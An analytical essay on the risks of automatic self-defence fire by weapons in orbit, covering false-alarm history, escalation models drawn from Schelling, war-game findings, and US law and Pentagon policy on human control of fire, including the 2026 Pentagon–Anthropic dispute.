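Automatic defences played little part in some of the latest shootings. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles, but Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. If a pilot was responsible, a lock that blocked fire at any aircraft returning a friendly signal might have prevented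 the losses, though it is unclear whether the F-15s were sending one.

On 4 December an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes the military's preliminary explanation, "incorrect targeting", which could mean an error by a person or a machine.

The case for automation is therefore stronger when the computer can veto a shot than when it can order one. A computer can catch an altitude that a frightened crew has misread or a friendly signal it has overlooked. If the computer can also fire without the crew's approval, the crew can't catch the computer's errors in time, though the Patriot and Gettysburg crews show how easily people can miss such errors.

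These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published a full count of how often the same defences correctly fired or held fire, and mistakes that harm nobody may stay secret. NORAD did not keep records of false computer messages before June 1980, though its officials thought there were two or three a year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that NORAD's repairs had not ended the false reports.

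### What carries over to orbit

There is no public record of an automatic weapon in orbit firing at the wrong object, but governments have disclosed so little about such weapons that this is not evidence of safety. The older cases are a better guide to the mistakes to expect. Some involved space, including the debris and the possible rocket body of 1979. In 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. The Soviet satellites that gave Petrov a false alarm had also only just entered service. New sensors encounter natural events that their designers did not foresee, and a new constellation of armed satellites would probably have the same problem at first.

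The consequences of a false alarm depend on whether there is a real object to hit. In November 1979 and September 1983 the reported missiles did not exist, so an interceptor sent after them would probably have found no target. The launch would still have wasted interceptors and might have alarmed Moscow. Misidentifying a real object is more dangerous, because the interceptor's sensor may work correctly and guide it to a collision. The aircraft shot down in 1988, 2003 and 2024 had all been misidentified.

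Crewed spacecraft travel in orbit, and civilian rockets pass through on their way to higher orbits. A computer can check those rockets against announced launches, but debris is hard to predict when it has just broken off or is about to re-enter the atmosphere.

Automatic collision avoidance by satellites is a newer source of confusion. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) reports that SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of such manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 a year, that one in 100 happens close enough to an armed platform to look suspicious, and that the platform misreads one in 10,000 of those as an attack. A platform would then fire wrongly about once in ten years. If all the manoeuvres happened that close, it would happen about ten times a year.

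People already disagree about what such movements mean. In 2021 China's crewed Tiangong space station moved twice to avoid satellites from SpaceX's Starlink network, and a Chinese source wondered whether the company was deliberately testing China's reaction. Nobody fired, so there was time to argue about the company's intent. If one side had an automatic defence and the other had automatic collision avoidance, a satellite might dodge debris, enter a keep-out zone and be fired on before either side knew it had moved.

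## Could one mistaken shot in orbit start a war?

One mistaken shot would probably not start a war by itself. The United States and Iran did not go to war over the airliner that USS Vincennes destroyed in 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war in September 1983 either, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In both cases leaders had days to argue about what had happened. A shot in orbit would be more dangerous if the loss made the victim fear a larger attack, or if another computer returned fire before anyone could explain the mistake.

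Gallagher and Sankaran, in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, write that countries have never broken the norm against deliberately destroying one another's satellites, so there is no record of how a country would react to such an attack. They add that a false alarm or a collision is far more dangerous during a war in Ukraine or a crisis over Taiwan than between countries on good terms. A mistaken shot might therefore lead to an apology or to retaliation, depending on relations at the time.

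### Hitting a launch or a crewed spacecraft

A boost-phase interceptor would destroy its target within minutes of launch, often close to the country that launched it. Suppose an American interceptor misidentifies an unannounced Chinese satellite launch as a missile and destroys the rocket. China might at first blame an engine failure. Once its sensors had detected the interceptor, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the shot was an error or the start of a larger attack. They would also have seen an American weapon stop a rocket launched from Chinese soil, where most of China's nuclear missiles are based.

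A prompt admission of the mistake would help, but the American government might need time to find out why its weapon had fired, especially if it had lost contact with the platform. China would also have to believe the admission, and a country planning a surprise attack would have good reason to call its first shot an accident.

Restraint would be harder if the shot killed a crew. The airliner cases suggest that even hundreds of deaths need not lead to war, but killing astronauts would look more like an attack on the state, because they are well-known public servants, many are military officers, and they often travel in government spacecraft.

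### Losing a satellite that gives nuclear warning

A country that lost its infrared warning satellites would have to wait several minutes longer for its first evidence of an attack, and would have only radar to rely on. An enemy might well blind the satellites just before launching its missiles, and without the satellites, the country would lack its quickest way to check that no missiles were coming.

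The same satellites also report shorter-range missiles in regional wars, so an enemy has a non-nuclear reason to attack them. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird draws on the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge to describe this problem on the ground. He imagines NATO driving back an invasion of the Baltic states around 2030, using swarms of autonomous weapons to suppress Russian air defences in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks as those defences. Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still could.

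An interceptor meant for missiles is unlikely to hit one of the main American warning satellites by accident, because it flies a few hundred kilometres up and many of those satellites are in the much higher geostationary orbit. In that orbit, the risk comes from armed escorts and other weapons stationed nearby. The United States is also developing satellites in low orbit to track hypersonic weapons, and interceptors could reach those. But Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, expects continuous coverage to require dozens or even hundreds of these satellites, so losing one would do little damage to the warning system.

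An automatic weapon defending a warning satellite could also cause trouble. *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age* (Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes an exercise that CSIS and the Secure World Foundation ran in November 2016. In one scenario, three objects that trackers had catalogued as debris began drifting towards a crisis area, and one moved close to another country's missile-warning satellite. The team that owned the objects soon moved them back to a safe distance. If an escort had been guarding the satellite with orders to fire at anything that came too close, it might have fired before the team could move the objects away.

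### Two automatic systems reacting to each other

Suppose a Chinese satellite dodges debris and enters the keep-out zone of an American platform, which automatically fires at it. A Chinese guard satellite nearby detects the shot, identifies the American platform as an attacker and fires at it. A second American platform detects that shot and fires in turn. Only the first computer has made a mistake, because each of the others has correctly recognised a real attack.

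Whether the exchange dies out depends on how many further hits each loss leads to. If each loss leads to half a further hit on average, the exchange ends after about two losses. If each leads to two, the losses double every round. In the earlier example, an interceptor launched from 50 kilometres away takes 32 seconds to arrive, so a round lasts 34 seconds if each computer needs two seconds to decide. Six rounds would destroy 63 satellites in less than three and a half minutes, while officers took nearly six minutes to conclusively reject a false alarm in November 1979.

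A real exchange would probably slow down sooner, because platforms would run out of interceptors and few satellites in low orbit stay within 50 kilometres of one another for long. The firing rule matters even more, because a platform that may shoot only at incoming weapons, and never at the satellite that launched them, destroys no satellites and so provokes far fewer replies. A runaway exchange requires both rules that permit counterattack and many armed satellites close together.

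*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the civilian example of the 2010 "flash crash", to which automated trading contributed and which wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off share prices within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the feared military equivalent. The military case looks worse because share prices mostly recovered the same day and an exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but nobody can restore a destroyed satellite or order two rival governments to stop together.

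The fighting may be hard to stop even if both governments want to end it. Laird warns that a computer programmed to exploit every advantage might treat a lull as an opportunity when the other side meant it as a sign of restraint. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) also warns that handing operations to machines could make a war harder to contain and to end.

### Schelling and the fear of surprise attack

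A weapon can also make war more likely without firing, by changing what each side expects of the other. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar expects this.

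Schelling found that such fears do not feed on each other and lead to an attack when the players are calm and calculating. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both sides start together 0, and being surprised −0.5. He then supposed that each side might attack by accident or out of irrationality, and that both knew the probability. If it is 20 per cent on each side, both still do better by waiting, and because both can see this, neither has any further reason to worry. Once the probability for either side passes 50 per cent, both attack, and fear alone never produces a result between these two.

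The result changes when the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a sound reason to accept more false alarms too. The danger can then grow even though neither side has chosen war.

Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a crisis, then adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. As each reacts to the other, both settle at 4 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths instead, both settle at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the risk keeps climbing.

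Both sides would gain from agreeing to make their systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how people will interpret future evidence, which inspecting the equipment would not show. This is especially true of automatic weapons, since a rival can photograph an armed satellite from 50 kilometres away and learn nothing about how much evidence its software requires before it fires.

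### A small model of striking first

The model below is illustrative. Its costs are on an arbitrary scale, with peace at zero:

- *a* is the cost of striking first against a side that waits.
- *b* is the cost of being struck while waiting.
- *c* is the cost when both sides strike.
- *p* is the believed chance that the other side will strike.

Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pb*. Striking therefore looks better when

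*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is a version of Schelling's condition, which compares the harm of attacking by mistake with the harm of mistakenly failing to attack. A higher threshold means better crisis stability, a state in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Defence makes being struck less costly | 40 | 85 | 80 | 0.89 |
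| The weapons make striking first cheaper | 10 | 100 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Both effects together | 10 | 85 | 80 | 0.67 |
| A likely response makes striking first costlier | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0.75 |

Automatic defence makes a crisis more stable if its only effect is to protect the platforms. When more platforms survive a surprise attack, *b* falls from 100 to 85, and striking first would make sense only if a government were at least 89 per cent sure that it would be attacked.

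But the same interceptors might also destroy an enemy's satellites at the start of a war, and then shoot down some of the missiles it fired in return. Either use would make striking first less damaging to the attacker. If *a* falls to 10 and the weapons give no protection, the threshold drops to 0.33. If they also protect as well as before, the threshold returns to 0.67, with no gain in stability.

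This concern partly explains why existing American missile defence is limited. Deaile writes that the United States has kept its interceptors few, and said so publicly, to avoid threatening Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. Golden Dome could upset this arrangement. Laird argues that Russia already sees accurate American conventional weapons, backed by missile defences, as a threat to its nuclear forces, and that autonomous weapons would strengthen that view.

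Fear of accidental fire raises *p*. Suppose leaders see a 25 per cent chance that their rival will attack deliberately and a separate 15 per cent chance that its automatic weapons will fire by mistake. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.75 × 0.85), or about 36 per cent. This exceeds a threshold of 0.33, which the chance of a deliberate attack alone would not.

That calculation wrongly treats a stray shot as a full attack. The victim's loss from one satellite would be far below 100, and leaders who recognised the mistake could leave it out of *p*. The danger arises when leaders cannot tell, in the first minutes, whether a shot is an isolated error or the start of a larger attack.

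### What the war games found

Much of the evidence about escalation in space comes from war games. *Preventing Space War* (Grego, 2015) describes one of the Pentagon's early games in a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which favours limits on space weapons. Players attacked an enemy's ground-based lasers to protect their own satellites and defuse the crisis, but the other side took the attack as an act of war and hostilities began. Other early games showed that blinding an opponent's satellites could eventually lead to a nuclear exchange.

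Waiting could be dangerous too. StrategyPage's *Space* (2001), a short news item, describes games in which American players held back until the enemy had used its anti-satellite weapons. The Americans lost parts of their missile-detection and reconnaissance networks and fought at a serious disadvantage. In games where they struck first, the enemy retaliated elsewhere. This is close to Schelling's dilemma, because being struck was very damaging and striking first was tempting but dangerous.

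Players do not always escalate, though. In an early game described in *Space Is Playing Field For Newest War Game*, the two sides spent four days on the edge of war without firing a shot.

By contrast, the conflict escalated in the US Air Force's 2010 Schriever game, which took place in a fictional 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame* (2011), about 600 people took part over four days. A country resembling China responded to a provocation by disabling the space and computer systems of an American ally. The United States came to the ally's aid, the attacks spread, and threats of retaliation did not stop them. Commanders often could not tell who had done what, and disagreed about whether jamming or even destroying a satellite should count as crossing a red line.

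The organisers had partly built this result into the game. A small group ran the attacking side and had decided in advance what would trigger its actions, while the American side imitated Washington's slower decision-making. The game is good evidence that deciding in advance is an advantage in a fast conflict, but it provides little evidence about accidents because the attacks were deliberate.

In the 2016 CSIS exercise, jamming sent one country's drone off course, and it accidentally hit another country's helicopter. The helicopter's owner suspected a third country of ramming it on purpose. By the end of the third move, the owner was jamming and dazzling satellites to prepare an air assault. But the organisers had placed the accident in the middle of a dispute over islands, so the collision was not the only cause of the escalation.

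Players in that exercise were generally reluctant to destroy anything in orbit. In the only physical attack there, one team steered two of its own dead satellites into an opponent's working ones. The other teams thought this excessive, but nobody attacked satellites in return, and the victim supported a ceasefire. A threat produced a stronger reaction than the collision did. When one team put its anti-satellite weapons on alert, an opponent immediately attacked the weapons' ground sites with special forces and cruise missiles. The team that had used its dead satellites as weapons said afterwards that it might not have done so if the anti-satellite weapons had not been put on alert.

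Harrison and colleagues warn against generalising from one exercise with 18 participants, most of whom knew enough about space to fear the consequences of a collision. Each team also had an hour to consider each move. An automatic weapon might be permanently on alert, and its owner's rivals might have only seconds to respond.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous forces led to escalation that nobody had intended. China was the leading power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and every side had autonomous forces. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They called the study exploratory, and the game concerned a regional conventional conflict,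 so it supports the general worry about speed more than any estimate of the risk in orbit.

More recent work focuses on ambiguity. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air and space power think tank, reported from a workshop that frequent jamming and "tests" had made the United States more tolerant of hostile acts that could escalate rapidly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Looks at US Options for Potential Escalating Conflict in Space* describes one of the scenarios, in which commercial satellites stopped working after two Chinese satellites came within 125 miles. An automatic rule based on distance might treat the two events as connected, without the check a person would want to make first.

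Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the official games. US Space Command held one in 2026 about a nuclear explosion in orbit, but Defense One (2026) reported that the command did not disclose the findings. The crisis is the most important part of a game for the question of accidental war, but Harrison and colleagues cite a complaint by the analyst Bruce MacDonald that players tend to hurry through it to reach the war.

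### Does it matter that the targets are machines?

Supporters of automatic fire can fairly point out that most objects in orbit are uncrewed. Peters and Beaver (2024) of the Heritage Foundation note in *America's Space Infrastructure* that an attack on satellites would kill no one directly. The restrained reaction to the collision in the CSIS exercise gives this argument some support. A government that loses one replaceable satellite and can see that the rest are safe has time to ask for an explanation or demand compensation.

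The argument is weaker when the target is hard to replace or its loss might be a sign of something worse to come. Peters and Beaver themselves fear that attacks on satellites could start a war that neither side wants. Because nobody has died, the victim may find it hard to justify a severe response, and without its satellites it may be unable to carry out a conventional response. An attacker who expects the victim to give in has more reason to strike first.

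A conflict between machines may also spread to people. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong recalls that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another while nobody much cared. But people died in the game, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

### Does a defence that survives make war less likely?

Schelling gives the strongest support for this claim. If each side's ability to retaliate would survive a surprise attack, neither has much reason to launch one or to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. He calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

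However, the protection must not also be usable for attack, as interceptors in orbit may be. Schelling's reasoning also supports waiting before firing, because a constellation that can lose a few satellites and still do its job gives people time to examine the evidence. Automatic self-defence fire adds to stability only where decoys, distance and the number of satellites would not give enough protection, such as in the narrow range of warning times where it improved survival in the earlier example. If spare satellites give the same protection, they lower *b* without adding the fear of accidental fire to *p*.

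### Could an automatic response deter an attack?

A threat to retaliate may be more convincing if nobody can lose their nerve and call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically, and others read that people controlled them.

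Automation made members of the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the politicians nine points more likely to favour backing down, though on average they did not find the automatic threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates. The effects are modest, and they come from a survey about nuclear coercion. Participants had to accept that the automatic system existed, whereas a government guarding satellites would have to persuade a sceptical rival that its system was real.

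Players in RAND's 2020 game chose different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. In a real crisis, the other side would have to notice the setting and believe it, and Schelling's point about hidden criteria makes that doubtful. The Soviet Dead Hand system is a partial precedent. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official, so even then a person had to order the launch.

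A rival also has to know what will provoke the response. After the 2010 Schriever wargame, Joseph Rouge, who directed the National Security Space Office, called for "an automatic response" to escalation. He meant a plan settled in advance, like the military's graded alert levels, and not necessarily a computer with authority to fire. Colonel Roger Vincent, whose office ran the game, argued that an adversary cannot respect a red line nobody has told it about. But the Mitchell Institute warned that red lines encourage adversaries to operate just short of them. Publishing a red line is therefore more useful for preventing a large, unmistakable attack than for preventing jamming or slow approaches.

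Deterrence works only on someone who can choose not to act. It cannot stop debris or a satellite with a broken thruster from drifting into a keep-out zone. The threat of automatic fire may even attract a third country that wants the other two to fight. Schelling noted that such a country could provoke a war with an act whose author was unclear. If the response were automatic, the country would need to deceive only a computer.

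## Who may decide to fire under present law and policy?

A 1987 American statute restricts automatic fire at missiles in the first minutes of their flight, but it does not clearly apply to an orbital weapon that fires to protect itself. Pentagon policy permits automatic weapons but requires senior officials to review many of them beforehand. International law limits when a country may use force in space, but no treaty in force specifies whether a person or a computer must decide to fire.

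### Section 224

Congress passed the American restriction, section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), during the Strategic Defense Initiative. It forbids federal agencies to support command systems that would let strategic defences open fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the post-boost phase, a small final stage releases the missile's warheads and decoys.

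The word "affirmative" seems to exclude a human on the loop, because a person who fails to stop a shot has not made an affirmative decision to fire. The section also applies to "damaging or lethal fire", so it covers firing at a missile with nobody aboard. But it requires a human decision only to "initiate" fire, so once someone has approved the engagement, a computer could apparently match interceptors to missiles without further approval.

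Section 224 applies to what a command system "would permit", so software with a fully automatic setting might break the law even if every commander left that setting off. Agencies also may not plan or fund such a system, or "otherwise support" its development. Companies in the interceptor contest pay for much of their own work, but "otherwise support" probably covers prizes.

The section is otherwise narrow. It covers only defence against ballistic missiles in their boost and post-boost phases. Congress left out the long middle of the flight, when a person has the most time to decide. The section also doesn't cover an armed escort guarding a communications satellite. A lawyer might argue that a boost-phase interceptor is still a strategic defence when it shoots at an attacking satellite, but that argument is uncertain because Congress wrote of defence "against ballistic missile threats".

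The word "strategic" is another possible gap. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress ordered the Missile Defense Agency in 2017 to develop a "regionally focused" layer of interceptors in orbit that would work in the boost phase. The Pentagon could argue that a defence against shorter-range missiles in a regional war is not strategic. But the same interceptor might be able to hit either kind of missile, and its command system would then need to comply with section 224 for one kind but not the other.

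### Does approval in advance count?

Section 224 does not specify when the person must decide. On a permissive reading, a commander who activates a constellation during a crisis has made the required affirmative decision for every later shot. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles planned for human authority to work this way. Authorizing shots in advance may also be the only way to stop a fast-burning missile without buying thousands more interceptors.

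If switching a weapon on were enough, as this reading holds, section 224 would prohibit almost nothing, because somebody always switches the weapon on. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a law without effect.

A middle position is more convincing. If an officer sees evidence that North Korea is preparing an attack and authorises fire at missiles from its territory for the next six hours, that officer has made a decision about a particular danger. A permission that stays in force for years, regardless of events, is much harder to describe as a decision to fire. But Congress did not write this distinction into the section or define an "appropriate level of authority". The decision need not be the president's, and the Pentagon could try to assign it to a fairly junior officer.

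A court may never settle these questions, because a plaintiff would normally have to show that a violation had harmed them. That leaves enforcement mainly to Congress. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that lawmakers cannot legally force an administration to follow a statute and have to rely on their control of funding, oversight and ultimately impeachment. It adds that the Trump administration has already refused to follow some of the previous year's defence legislation.

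### Is section 224 still in force?

Section 224 appears to still be in force. A government compilation dated February 2025 prints it in full but marks section 222 of the same act as repealed. A mid-2026 copy of the U.S. Code notes also lists section 224 without a repeal. Those notes record the repeal or transfer of many old missile defence provisions in December 2024, so the lack of such an entry for section 224 is evidence that it remains law.

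There are two reasons to doubt that the ban is still in force. The section's heading refers to SDI, which no longer exists, but the operative sentence refers to "strategic defense" and does not name the programme. The Code's editors also summarise the ban in the past tense, but they do the same for many other old provisions, and an editor's summary cannot repeal a law.

Other parts of the 1987 act support the view that section 224 survived. Congress set section 227, which created a research centre for SDI, to expire five years after its first contract, but gave section 224 no expiry date. In 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, lawmakers updated section 223 to refer to Russia and the other new states, which suggests that they still considered this part of the act to be in force.

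### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon last made a major revision to it in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

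The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" precisely. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

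The 2023 version exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment.
- Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels that are already on operations, again by firing only at equipment.
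- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, are exempt as well.

If a satellite counts as an uncrewed vehicle, its automatic self-defence fire could be exempt from senior review. The exemption would apply only if an operator supervised the weapon and could step in before it did unacceptable damage. That is doubtful when the satellite must fire within nine seconds, and impossible if an enemy has jammed the link.

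The statute and the directive therefore leave different gaps.

| Automatic shot | Section 224 | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| At a long-range missile in the boost or post-boost phase | Requires an affirmative human decision | Requires senior review |
| At a missile in the middle of its flight | Does not apply | Probably requires senior review |
| At an object threatening the platform | Probably does not apply | May be exempt from senior review if a person supervises |
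| Jamming an approaching satellite | Does not apply | Exempt from senior review |

The weakest rules apply to self-defence fire, where the evidence is usually poorer and less is at stake.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the Pentagon follows its own procedure. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. The American "space control weapons" already in orbit may have gone through a review or not needed one.

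### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The exemptions in the 2023 version may therefore have changed.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires testing and holds commanders responsible. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. Unlike section 224, the memorandum does not require anyone to approve a shot before it is fired, but a presidential memorandum cannot override a statute.

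CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends a more basic change: treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. This would suit Golden Dome, where an interceptor may not look autonomous because it only flies where the network sends it, even when software elsewhere in the network has identified the target and ordered the launch. A review of the interceptor alone would miss the decision to fire.

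In a letter objecting to the 90-day deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Other countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. A rival could cause such an incident in orbit by baiting an automatic platform into shooting at a harmless satellite, though Gallego was not writing specifically about orbit.

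### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

General Guetlein described his plan to reporters and an audience in Alabama on 11 August 2026. According to Defense Daily, he wants to let "the warfighter" choose how much of the process to automate, from none to all. He expects operators to move towards full automation as a battle speeds up, because events will move too fast for people. He said artificial intelligence would mainly combine data from many sensors, but he also wants it to help choose the best weapon for each threat, complete the steps needed to fire, and assess the damage.

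Guetlein was describing all of Golden Dome, which also includes Patriot batteries and other weapons on the ground and at sea. Section 224 does not restrict a fully automatic setting for a Patriot battery that shoots at missiles near the end of their flight. The same setting for boost-phase interceptors would be lawful only if choosing it counted as an affirmative human decision to fire. It would also make the interceptors autonomous weapons under the directive, which exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode.

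Under this plan, whoever is allowed to select full automation effectively holds release authority. Guetlein did not say what rank that person would hold, or whether they would need permission from the president or the secretary of defense.

Other Pentagon statements from 2026 are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg obtained a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's story, reprinted by NDTV, the doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both could be true if the official meant present practice and the doctrine refers to the future. But the Pentagon intends to demonstrate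 the system that includes Guetlein's fully automatic setting in 2028, so that future may be fairly close.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, over limits on the military use of its technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, used Golden Dome to explain his objection to those limits. He said there might be only 90 seconds to respond to an attack, and that automatic fire in space carried little risk.

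According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for what he called "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better technology could eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but it would not necessarily satisfy the demand that a human decide.

Michael's example is difficult for Anthropic because a rule requiring a person to approve each shot could let a nuclear missile through. Whether 90 seconds is too short depends on the missile and how many interceptors are in orbit. His claim about risk is weaker, because a boost-phase interceptor might hit a nuclear power's satellite launch by mistake.

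Section 224 also complicates Michael's argument. For boost-phase defence, Anthropic's demand for a human decision was close to what Congress had required since 1987. If Michael wanted interceptors that could fire without one, his main obstacle was that statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the software.

The two sides may also have had different weapons in mind. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A supervised interceptor that picks its own targets is autonomous under the directive, but many people would reserve "fully autonomous" for a weapon that nobody can stop. A program that recognises rocket plumes also need not resemble a general-purpose model such as Claude, so doubts about the reliability of one do not necessarily apply to the other.

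The June memorandum addressed the power of suppliers in general, without naming Anthropic. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The policy has a sensible reason, since a government could not rely on a missile defence that a contractor might switch off during an attack. But the policy also removes a possible outside check on how the Pentagon uses automation, which makes the rules set by Congress more important.

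### What Congress may change

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. This would be useful because such records have not always been kept; NORAD, for example, kept no records of its false computer messages before June 1980.

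The bill would not require a person to approve each shot, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's only absolute ban concerns decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so it would not affect interceptors that destroy their targets by collision. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

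Senator Adam Schiff proposed tighter limits in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. A weapon would have to complete its engagements within a set time, area and group of potential targets. A commander would have to review any attack outside those limits before it began. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. These rules would make it hard to leave a constellation permanently authorised to fire at whatever its software classified as hostile.

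Schiff's bill also covers jamming, when automation most clearly helps a platform to survive. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected, but the bill lets that person select "general classes" of targets. An officer could perhaps select "missiles rising from this base" before the link failed, and the interceptors could continue to attack them. The platform could not fire on an unexpected attacker outside the selected classes.

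*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. A five-second delay would shorten the reach of the interceptor in the earlier worked example by 20 kilometres, so defending against a Hwasong-18 would require roughly a tenth more interceptors. That increase would be modest, but five seconds is too short to examine a doubtful warning. In any case, the proposal excludes "time-critical defensive systems", which would probably include most weapons in orbit.

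None of these proposals is likely to become law easily. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month in protest at the war with Iran, as War on the Rocks reported in October. Early in December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described weak support in the bill for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which suggests that lawmakers had not settled the bill's contents.

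If the Senate committee's rules fail now, they may return next year. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal that the committee's rules are largely based on, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### International law

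The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not interceptors, lasers or armed escorts. It also requires a government to consult other countries before an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of space. A computer with two seconds to act cannot consult anyone, but a government could do so before it deployed the weapon, and explain where its keep-out zones were and what would make the platform fire. Such a detailed consultation seems unlikely, because the United States has not even disclosed what kind of weapons it has in orbit.

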